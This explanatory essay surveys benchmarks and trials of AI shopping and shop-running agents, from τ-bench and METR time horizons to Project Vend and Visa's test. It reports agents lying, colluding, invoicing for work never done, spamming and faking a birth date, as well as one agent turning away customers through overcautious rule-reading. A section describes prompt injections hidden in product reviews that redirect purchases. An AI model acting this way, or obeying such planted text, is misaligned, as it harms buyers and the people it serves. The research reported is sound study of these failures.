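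τ-bench tests customer service, which shares many operations with shopping. The agent can look up and change records in an imitation shop's database, which holds 50 products and 1,000 orders, while GPT-4 plays the customer. The agent also receives the shop's written policy. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's replies contain the information that the customer needed. Even this can pass an agent that broke the rules, for instance by issuing a return before the customer had confirmed it.

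In the first results, from June 2024, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2 percent of attempts at retail tasks and 35.2 percent at airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail was below 25 percent. In a sample of 36 failures that Yao and colleagues traced to the agent, about 55 percent came from getting details wrong, such as picking a lamp that did not match the customer's preferences. Another 25 percent came from wrong decisions. In one case, the shop allowed only one exchange per order, so the agent needed to identify every item to be exchanged before starting. It exchanged one item immediately and then could not exchange the second.

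Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task k times in a row, averaged over all tasks. If an agent has an 80 percent chance of success on every task, its pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally hard, as they are here. An agent that always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest also averages 80 percent, but its pass^8 is 80 percent. If it always succeeds on half of the tasks and has a 60 percent chance on the others, its average is the same and its pass^8 is about 51 percent.

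GPT-4o's results fit this pattern. If its chance of success had been 61.2 percent on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2 percent, far below what Yao and colleagues measured. The model must therefore have been quite dependable on some tasks and poor on others. This is better for a buyer than the average suggests, provided someone has tested the buyer's own kind of order.

Later models have done much better. The successor test, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer must also use tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025). In December 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 98.7 percent on these tasks for GPT-5.2. Even if the failures were spread evenly across tasks, that average would imply a pass^8 of about 90 percent. The retail and telecom scores come from different tasks, so they do not measure progress on a single test. Still, the telecom score is hard to reconcile with the idea that language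 models cannot be consistent in tasks of this length.

### The planning critique

Subbarao Kambhampati and Karthik Valmeekam, computer scientists at Arizona State University, argued that language models do not plan at all, and instead reproduce pieces of plans that resemble their training text. A lower error rate per step would not answer this objection. A planner has to work out how each action changes what is possible later, which the τ-bench agent failed to do with its single exchange.

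In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues asked models for complete plans in small artificial worlds. In one, Blocksworld, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. A program checked whether each plan would work. GPT-4, the best model they tested, produced working plans for about 12 percent of problems on average. Its results got worse when the researchers replaced the names of actions and objects with unrelated words, a change that doesn't alter the logic of the puzzle or affect a conventional planning program.

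In one reply, Kambhampati's own group proposed that a language model should suggest plans and a separate, reliable program should check them and report any faults back to the model. A shop's website already does some of this checking when it rejects an incomplete address or an expired card.

The second piece of evidence against the original claim came from tests of models that reason at length before answering. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8 percent of those with disguised names, but only about 24 percent of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. The original claim was therefore too strong for this newer kind of model, but o1-preview, which is now two years old, still did worse on longer problems.

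The puzzles also require more planning ahead than most orders do. A model in Blocksworld had to write the whole plan without seeing the result of any move, while a shopping agent sees a new page after every click and can change course. Planning ahead matters most when an action rules out other options, and an order for one pack of batteries involves few such actions before payment.

### The length of task a model can complete

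METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. An agent can make errors during an attempt and still succeed if it corrects them. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes an expert two hours.

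Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. They attributed the growth mainly to better reliability and adaptation to mistakes, which are the two quantities in the repair formula, and to better logical reasoning and tool use.

The philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) whether agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a person. This is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps. If the rate is constant, tasks an agent completes 80 percent of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and tasks it completes 99 percent of the time are about a seventieth as long. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50 percent success rate on tasks that take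 people roughly 55 minutes and an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take them roughly 20 minutes. A constant rate would predict 18 minutes at 80 percent, close to METR's figure, and 48 seconds at 99 percent, which is too short for a person to order batteries.

Horizons have grown much longer since then. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, Ord's constant rate implies that these models would succeed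 99 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about 35 minutes. The battery order takes well under 35 minutes, so they would complete it at least that reliably if buying things online resembled the tasks in METR's tests.

Time horizons measured on the original tasks don't apply directly to online shopping, because the two kinds of work are only weakly alike. The original set consisted mostly of software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning tasks, with some general reasoning, and a program could score all of them. Websites present other difficulties, such as pop-ups and tiny calendars. GPT-5.1 completed at most 73.3 percent of WorkArena's short office tasks, although Opus 4.5, a model from the same period, had a five-hour horizon on software.

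The latest numbers are also imprecise. According to Cotra, the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model had solved nearly every task in the set. When METR (2026) revised the tasks in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of METR's data, finds that human time predicts difficulty well overall, but that the relationship bends between 2 and 30 minutes, so doubling a task's length does not always add the same amount of difficulty. The November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), includes longer tasks, but its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

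Models do worse on tasks whose answers a program can't check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

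The writer Ramez Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR-style estimates at 80 percent success are 33 times the horizon OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times the horizon Google observes. Naam derived those estimates from the models' scores on another index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion, but the conversion would have to be off by a factor of more than 30 to explain all of it.

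### Running a shop

Running a shop takes weeks, involves many orders, and requires decisions that no instruction spells out, whereas a single order takes minutes and the buyer can check it against the instruction. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (July 2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed such a task as a successor to the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a person's. He would give the AI $100,000 and instruct it to make $1 million "on a retail web platform in a few months".

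To pass, the AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run advertising. People could still approve certain decisions, open the bank account and sign documents. Suleyman thought something like this could be as little as two years away. The test is useful because money in an account is harder to fake than conversation. But most human sellers would fail to multiply their capital by ten in a few months, so failing the test would be weak evidence that an AI can't run a shop.

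Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine, ordering stock by email and setting prices (Backlund and Petersson, *Vending-Bench*, 2025). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run shows how one error can lead to another. The model could not stock its machine, searched for a support team that did not exist, and sent an email announcing that the business had closed because of "complete system failure". The simulation kept running, so the model then sent an emergency message about unauthorised fees. In its best run, the same model managed the machine well.

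In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' harsher version of the simulation, suppliers may overcharge or switch the goods, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. Its score is its bank balance after a simulated year, in which it exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages. On the leaderboard in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

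Runs of this length are a good test of the pⁿ argument. If each of 3,000 messages had a one in 1,000 chance of ruining the business, only 5 percent of businesses would survive. Judging by their average balances, the leading models either make serious errors far less often than that or recover from them. Andon Labs reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and find products at good prices. GPT-6 Astra multiplied its money by 31, more than Suleyman asked for. But a given multiple is easier to reach from $500 than from $100,000, and the customers were simulated.

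A model can also reach a high balance through conduct that an owner would reject. In a July 2026 post quoted in *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (2026), TechCrunch wrote that Opus 5 had "lied and colluded" its way to a record profit in the simulation. Success with one machine also does not guarantee success with several. *AutoVend* (2026) simulates a network of machines that share a warehouse, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five models tested did worse than a simple stock-control rule.

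### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the company's chat system. People at Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, played the wholesaler. The agent's email tool could not send real email. The first phase therefore tested the agent's buying decisions, while people did the purchasing.

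Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused orders for harmful substances, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. It gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked. When an employee pointed out that nearly all of its customers qualified for its staff discount, it said it would end the codes but brought them back within days.

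Overnight from 31 March to 1 April, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then told customers that it would deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. It stopped after inventing a meeting at which Anthropic's security staff had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not say what triggered the episode or why it ended. The agent recovered through a second invention, so an observer who checked only the final state would have missed two errors.

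The December report on the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent running on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices in a web browser, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers, so that a person would check every purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

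Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a procedure that required the agent to look up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but they were realistic. A second agent, installed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped less. It granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and the two agents sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. Both ran on the same model, so they shared many weaknesses. A separate agent that designed and sold branded goods was more successful.

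The model, the tools and the instructions all changed, so the results can't show how much each contributed. Anthropic's employees, who were the customers, also grew tired of haggling. When they did try to mislead the agents, they often succeeded. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that US law has banned such deals since 1958. Claudius also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee had become chief executive, and people had to step in.

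Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try the system. The reporters talked it into giving away all of its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). This kind of failure does not fit the pⁿ formula because it does not occur at random in a certain share of attempts. A customer who finds a sentence that works can use it every time.

### Real businesses in 2026

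In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and gave an AI manager called Luna the power to hire people and a budget of $100,000, the amount Suleyman had proposed. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder. According to a headline carried by Slashdot, by September the shop was losing money fast and a visiting journalist saw no customers.

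Other trials gave agents less help and went worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300 and a computer, with instructions to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. One agent billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and the experimenters cancelled the invoices. Another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Almost all the agents put themselves in a sleep mode for most of the time.

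The trial closest to Suleyman's test began on 30 November 2026. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each devised and started five businesses, all of which lost money. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a browser and email, and the rules banned human help and unsolicited messages (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
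|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

A model could rank well by doing little. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little on advertising, and it turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too literally. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service and asked for human help 21 times. Gemini 4 Neon got past more of these obstacles without help, but twice entered a made-up date of birth on a sign-up form. Claude Fable 5.2 sold funeral programmes and building permit reports, and lost its money mainly on advertising. Few new businesses run by people would make a profit in 77 hours either, so the losses are weak evidence about what the models could do in the few months that Suleyman allowed.

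The agents in these last two trials did buy things. Those at Bottleneck Labs spent about $360 on real transactions, and those in Make Me a Million-Bench paid for the Google advertisements that brought in all 12 sales. They failed as merchants largely because they could not find enough customers. An agent asked to order AAA batteries for under $15 does not have that problem, because the person asking has already decided what to buy and how much to spend.

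## Choosing the product the person wanted

Even the battery request, which gives a size, a price limit and a day, does not specify a brand, the number of batteries in the pack, or whether the $15 includes delivery. An agent that reads every page and clicks every button correctly still has to decide these details, and it can place a valid order for something the buyer did not want.

This can happen even when the instruction is complete. In a simulated market called *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), a buyer wanted the highest-quality product that cost no more than $140 and had a warranty of at least 12 months. Two products met both conditions. One cost $91 and had a quality score of 82, while the other cost $108 and scored 96. Claude Sonnet 5 bought the cheaper one. It had permission to buy either product, and the order and payment went through, so a test that checked only for a completed purchase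 would have counted this as a success.

Buyers usually leave more unsaid than this one did. Their wishes may also conflict, for example if the only packs that arrive by Friday cost $17.

### Visa's test of 22 agents

In November 2026, the payments company Visa (2026) published results for 22 agents, each running on a different model, in 15 shopping scenarios. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the agents shopped for a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance. Another AI agent played the customer. It had a list of requirements but volunteered only some of them, and the agent under test had to find out the rest in conversation. In one scenario, the customer wanted a TV, mentioned a brand that a relative had recommended, and had a membership with a supplier. The agent had to find out the budget, a video format needed for family recordings, and what the customer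 needed for gaming.

To pass, an agent had to uncover every requirement and then make the right decision, which was to buy nothing if no product fitted. An agent that guessed the right TV without asking enough questions failed.

Visa says each agent attempted every scenario three times, for 45 runs per agent and 990 in total. Roberts writes of 15 shopping expeditions per agent, but an agent cannot score 82 percent in 15 attempts, since 12 passes would be 80 percent and 13 would be 87.

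| Agent | Pass rate | Runs passed out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Best two, running on Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse | 82% | 37 |
| Claude agent, third | 76% | 34 |
| OpenAI agent, sixth | 64% | 29 |
| Weakest | 29% | 13 |
| All 22 together | 57% | – |

The ranking is less certain than it looks from the percentages, because only five runs separate the Claude agent from the OpenAI agent. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 50 to 77 percent for the OpenAI agent and 69 to 91 percent for each of the leaders. The overall average also fell slightly, from 57.2 percent in Visa's first announcement to 56.6 percent in a report on its announcement in Taiwan a week later, 蘇 (2026), *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*, which gives no reason for the change.

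Agents passed all three attempts at the same scenario in 34.2 percent of cases (pass^3). If every attempt had the same chance of success, the figure would be only 19 percent. Success was concentrated in some scenarios, as it was for GPT-4o on τ-bench, but an agent that passed a scenario once still could not be relied on to pass it again.

The failures would often have cost money, because the agent still bought something in 54 percent of failed runs, or about 23 percent of all runs. Some of these purchases may have suited the shopper by luck, since Visa also failed agents that had not uncovered every requirement. Roberts notes that it is still unclear who would be liable for an agent's rogue purchases.

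The study tests finding a product much more than paying for one. Visa plans to add checkout, payment and order placement later. Anyone can try the test on Visa's website, but the announcement gives no pass rate for people, so the 57 percent can't show whether agents are worse at this than a human shop assistant.

Visa sells payment services for AI agents, so it has a stake in how people see the problem. Two months before the study, its chief product and strategy officer wrote that letting an AI press the buy button was "not a question of AI model capabilities" (Forestell (2026), in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*). Visa's own test found that models often failed before they reached the payment page. This result could create demand for safeguards, but it could also put buyers off agents altogether, so it doesn't obviously serve Visa's interests.

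### Asking, and using the answer

In Visa's test, the five agents that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2 percent of runs, and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4 percent. Part of this gap comes from the scoring rule, because no agent could pass without uncovering every requirement. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much asking better questions improves purchases.

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tests whether an agent can recommend a product that meets all of a shopper's requirements. Researchers at the online marketplace Shopee built its 662 tasks from real Amazon products, with about ten requirements per task. Some requirements are in the shopper's request and others are in a stored profile that the agent can open. The agent learns the rest only by asking the right questions. A script supplies the answers, so a simulated shopper can't make one attempt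 easier than another by revealing more. The best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.6, recommended a fully suitable product in 57.1 percent of tasks, and the weakest did so in 19.5 percent.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met 88.1 percent of the requirements in the request, but only 69.8 percent of those in the shopper's profile and 70.9 percent of those it had to ask about. Almost every model opened the profile but still recommended products that did not match the preferences in it, so retrieving the information was not the main problem.

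Asking questions in more tasks did not lead to better choices. GPT-5.4 asked the shopper something in every task, nearly always at the start. Opus 4.6 searched first and asked in at most a fifth of tasks, yet it met about the same share of the hidden requirements and found a fully suitable product more often. However, its long searches left about 15 percent of tasks unfinished, compared with fewer than 1 percent for GPT-5.4.

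The seven models succeeded in 51.8 percent of tasks on average when the request implied at most one requirement without stating it, but in only 27.2 percent when it implied three or more. Adding stated requirements did not cause a similar drop. This is encouraging for the battery order, whose size, price limit and deadline are all explicit.

A shopping agent can fail by buying too little or too much, and a single success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) tests agents with a simulated customer who may withhold hints about size, colour, fit or budget. It scores the basket on precision, the share of items in the basket that the customer wanted, and recall, the share of wanted items that reached the basket. If the customer wanted only a pack of batteries and the agent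 adds the right pack and a charger, recall is 100 percent but precision is 50 percent. An empty basket has a recall of zero, but the buyer loses only time.

Kim, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticShop*, tried to infer preferences from the purchase histories and reviews of real Amazon customers. They turned these into shopping profiles, each with a checklist covering brand, price, reviews, function, appearance and conditions of purchase. Eight systems then searched the open web for products. Claude Sonnet 4 with web search got the highest score for any type of request, meeting 37.9 percent of the checklist. When given an exact product title, it found the right brand and type of product 86 percent of the time, so its failures were mostly in matching the customer's other preferences.

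These scores understate how well the systems judged products, because many of their links didn't lead to a working product page. ChatGPT's search failed in this way in about a quarter of cases. The systems also date from 2025 or earlier. Recommendations over budget accounted for about 70 percent of failures on price, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the systems had trouble adding up base price, shipping, tax and discounts from different parts of a page. This matters for the battery order, because a $4.99 delivery charge would put an $11.49 pack over the $15 limit.

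### What agents choose when the request leaves room

Several packs of AAA batteries will usually meet all the conditions, so the agent has to choose among them on other grounds. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) studied such choices with ACES, a simulated shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. The instruction asked only for a good product of a certain kind, such as a stapler or toothpaste. The researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, so they could measure how each of these features affected how often an agent chose a product.

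They summarised the choices with a standard formula from economics. Each product j receives a score Uⱼ, the sum of its points for position, labels, price, rating and reviews, and the probability that the agent chooses it is

exp(Uⱼ) ÷ [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(U₈)]

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to a product's score, and being in the second column added another 0.557 compared with the fourth column. If all eight products are otherwise identical, the model has a 4.5 percent chance of choosing the one in the bottom right corner and about a 27 percent chance of choosing the one in the second column of the top row. All three models tested chose products in the top row more often, but GPT-4.1 tended to choose from the first column and Gemini 2.5 Flash from the third and fourth.

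Labels and ratings also had large effects. The table shows how the chance of selection changes for a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

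Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The position effect also persisted when they received a plain ranked list of product data instead of a web page. An agent that uses structured calls may therefore avoid clicking errors but still favour products the shop puts near the top. In a separate experiment, a language model rewrote one product's description without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model, although the change was not statistically significant in three-quarters of cases.

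These effects were strongest when the buyer had expressed no preference. When the instruction specified a brand, a colour or a budget, the newest models in the study almost always complied. They more often overlooked small differences that the instruction didn't mention. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7 percent of trials. Allouah and colleagues did not test people on the same pages, but they cite earlier research in which position and shop endorsements also influenced human buyers. The models were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers.

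An agent might be expected to make up for such habits by looking at far more offers than a person would. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, found the opposite in a simulated market where customers' agents ordered from agents representing restaurants or building contractors. They calculated the benefit of each purchase to the customer as

U = V × F − P

V is the value to the customer of having the whole request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. A customer who wants a $10 meal therefore gains $10 if the meal is right and loses $10 if it lacks one requested item.

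When Bansal and colleagues gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, increasing the list from three businesses to a hundred reduced the total benefit to customers by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see, and all tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. A shopping agent on an ordinary website doesn't receive proposals this way, but it could make a similar mistake by choosing the first battery listing that looks acceptable.

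### Pages that steer the buyer

Agents give sellers a new way to influence purchases. In a prompt injection, someone places text worded as an instruction where a model will read it. The harness passes the buyer's request and the shop's page to the model together, and the model has no reliable way to treat only the request as a command. An instruction in a product review can therefore change what the agent buys.

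Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, measured how often hidden instructions can manipulate shopping agents in an imitation shop. They put the instructions only where ordinary sellers and reviewers can edit the page, such as in reviews, ratings and product details. Two browser agents, each tested with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, carried out normal shopping tasks. The attacks succeeded in 42 to 69 percent of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model. Attacks that harmed the user succeeded about half the time but disrupted the user's task in fewer than a fifth of runs, so the buyer would often see a finished order with no sign of trouble.

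An instruction worked best when following it meant buying something close to what the buyer wanted. Attempts to push a particular product succeeded in 71 percent of runs with one agent and 79 percent with the other when the product was the kind requested, but in only about 30 percent when it was a different kind. So an agent looking for AAA batteries is more likely to buy a dishonest seller's batteries than the same seller's headphones.

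When Wang and colleagues paired a malicious negative review with a contradictory high star rating, the attack's success rate fell from 56 to 19 percent with GPT-5 but stayed at 86 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker who writes the review can also choose the rating, and so can easily avoid the contradiction. The researchers did not test defences. Both models date from 2025, so newer agents may do better or worse.

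Pages can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions, as with the preselected subscription in the invented battery order. In a small experiment with three packs of a soft drink, Wang and colleagues added false promotional claims to the image of the 15-pack and changed nothing else. The agent went from choosing that pack 10 percent of the time to choosing it 77 percent of the time. When a low customer rating appeared beside the altered image, the agent chose the pack 23 percent of the time.

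None of these experiments tested people on the same pages, so they don't show whether agents or people are misled more often. That probably depends on the method used to mislead them. A person who finds a command in a product review will see that a stranger wrote it, so hidden instructions are mainly a danger to agents. Labels warning that only a few items remain are meant to hurry people, but they did not make any of the three models in ACES more likely to choose a product.

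### What to ask before buying batteries

An agent that asked about every detail the buyer left out of the battery order would save the buyer little effort. It can look up some facts, such as a saved address or the last pack the buyer ordered, and assume others if a mistake would do little harm.

| Open point | What the agent should do | Cost of a wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery address | Ask if the account has none, or several | The batteries go elsewhere and miss Friday |
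| No pack meets both the price limit and the deadline | Ask which can give way | The buyer overspends, or has no batteries on Friday |
| Whether $15 includes delivery and tax | Assume it does | The agent passes over a pack the buyer would have accepted |
| One purchase or a subscription | Assume one purchase | The buyer has to reorder later |
| Disposable or rechargeable | Assume disposable, unless past orders suggest otherwise | A return, or a pack the buyer can't recharge |
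| Number of batteries | Assume a common pack size, or repeat the last order | A second order, or a few dollars spent on spares |
| Brand | Assume any well-reviewed brand | A small difference in price or battery life |

It is safer for the agent to assume that the $15 includes delivery, because the buyer loses less if that assumption is wrong. The agent may only have to come back with a question, whereas wrongly assuming that the $15 excludes delivery would lead it to spend money the buyer had not agreed to spend. It still needs to know the full cost before it pays, and all four shops that *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) examined in depth left either a total or a refund term unclear.

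An agent should ask the buyer a question when p × L is greater than q, where p is the probability that the agent's assumption is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and q is the cost of interrupting the buyer. Suppose the buyer would pay 50 cents to avoid an interruption, and the wrong type of battery would cost $12. The agent should then ask if the chance of a mistake is above about 4 percent. For a TV, where a mistake might cost $300, the threshold is one in 600, so the agent should ask about nearly everything. Visa's rule that an agent must uncover every requirement makes sense for TVs and laptops. But under that rule, an agent that sensibly bought the right pack of batteries without asking about the brand would fail, so the 57 percent pass rate doesn't predict how often agents would get the battery order right.

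*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) finds that whether an agent should buy without asking depends on how good its grounds are for the purchase, whether the buyer can undo it, the price and the urgency. Current models often went ahead when people would have wanted them to stop. People also disagreed about where to draw the line. For example, one buyer may accept any AAA batteries that arrive by Friday, while another may want to approve even a change of brand. A few of a person's past judgements helped locate that person's line more than any change of model or instructions that the researchers tried.

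## Whether shops let agents in

An agent can understand the battery order perfectly and still fail to place it, because the shop may block it. This never happens in a simulated shop. On a live site, meaning a working public website with its own defences, an attempt can fail because the agent lacks a necessary ability, the website doesn't allow what it is trying to do, or the pages leave out information it needs. Suppose an agent attempts 100 orders, shops refuse it 20 times, and it completes 64 of the other 80. Its overall success rate is 64 percent, which measures how often buyers get what they ordered. Its success rate where shops let it in is 80 percent, which is the better measure of the model. A more capable model would raise the second rate but might still meet the same 20 refusals.

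Shops had reasons to keep software out long before language models. Some programs copy prices, try stolen passwords or buy up scarce tickets. A site's owner can publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. In August 2025, Amazon used this file to exclude software from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. The file is not legally binding and bots can ignore it, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*.

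Many sites therefore also use a bot-management service, which uses technical details and behaviour to estimate whether a visitor is a program. The service can admit the visitor, block it, or show it a test meant for people. Browsers and other programs send a short label, the user-agent string, with each request, and an agent's developer can use it to identify the visitor as an agent.

### A test of the shops

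Most shopping tests give different agents the same tasks. *Get In, Decide, Prove*, an October 2026 paper from the company Evolutionairy AI, instead keeps the buyer's instruction fixed and varies the shop. It examines whether an agent can reach the offer by a route the merchant permits, whether the merchant's own statements are enough to determine if the offer meets the instruction, and what evidence would later prove which terms the agent accepted.

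The researchers visited sites using three methods, which they call profiles. The declared bot is a simple program that requests pages and sends a label naming itself and its operator. The declared headless browser is a full browser that runs without a visible window and sends a similar label. Both stop at any barrier. The user-present browser runs on a person's own device and sends the browser's ordinary label. An AI assistant operates it, and the person approves each step.

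At three of four large merchants (an airline, a resort and a hotel), the offer pages blocked both declared profiles but opened in the user-present browser. Even with access, the terms of a purchase could still be unclear. The airline promised cancellation without penalty within 24 hours on one policy page but excluded part of the fare from refunds on another. At all four merchants, the only evidence of the terms before purchase was the agent's own record.

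The researchers then sent the declared profiles to the home pages of 555 sites. Neither profile could read the page at 105 of them, or 18.9 percent. The share was about 8 percent for sports venues and for hotels, 29 percent for retailers and 43 percent for travel companies. The travel figure rests on only 35 sites, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 28 to 59 percent. At 76 of the 105 sites, both profiles got a challenge, a block page or an error message. The others failed for various reasons, including pages that never loaded, so not all of the 105 had refused the visitors.

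An agent buying batteries can try another shop if one refuses it, but refusals are probably not independent. If they were, and each retailer had a 29 percent chance of being unreadable, an agent would find three in a row unreadable only about 2.5 percent of the time. The researchers could identify the bot-management service at 91 of the sites that refused at least one profile, and 61 of those used the same one. If that service blocks an agent at one shop, it may also block it at the others that use it.

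In a third test, the researchers looked for the full cost of one item at each of 330 merchants, nearly all of them retailers. The imaginary buyer lived in New York and had a budget 25 percent above the displayed price. With the declared bot, the full cost was clear at 18 merchants and unclear at 178, because of tax at 137 and shipping at 41. The test was inconclusive at the rest.

This result makes shopping look harder than it is, because the researchers never opened a basket or a checkout, where many shops add tax and shipping. An agent that is allowed to go that far can read the total before it pays. The scoring rules also didn't allow for what an agent could work out. If a page mentioned tax without giving a rate, the total was left undecided, even for a $10 pack with free delivery, which would need a 50 percent sales tax to reach $15. When an AI model reread 192 of the verdicts on prices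 and terms, it agreed with only 57 percent of the failures. Most of the disagreements involved terms that the page did state, so the count of 18 may be too low.

The researchers describe the work as a pilot that does not validate their measurements. Each of the four detailed assessments rests on one visit and one rater, an AI assistant that had helped write the scoring rules. The survey of 555 sites covered home pages on one day, from one location in Canada. It drew on merchants that two payment processors had named as clients, which favours large brands. A partner of Evolutionairy AI that runs a shopping agent supplied 240 of the 330 merchants in the third test.

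The researchers also sent no undeclared visitor for comparison, so they cannot tell whether a site refused declared agents, all software, or visitors from that location. Their probes carried no cryptographic signature, so some of the same sites might admit an agent whose operator they can verify. If sites do refuse agents for identifying themselves, developers have a reason not to identify their agents.

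### Amazon and Perplexity

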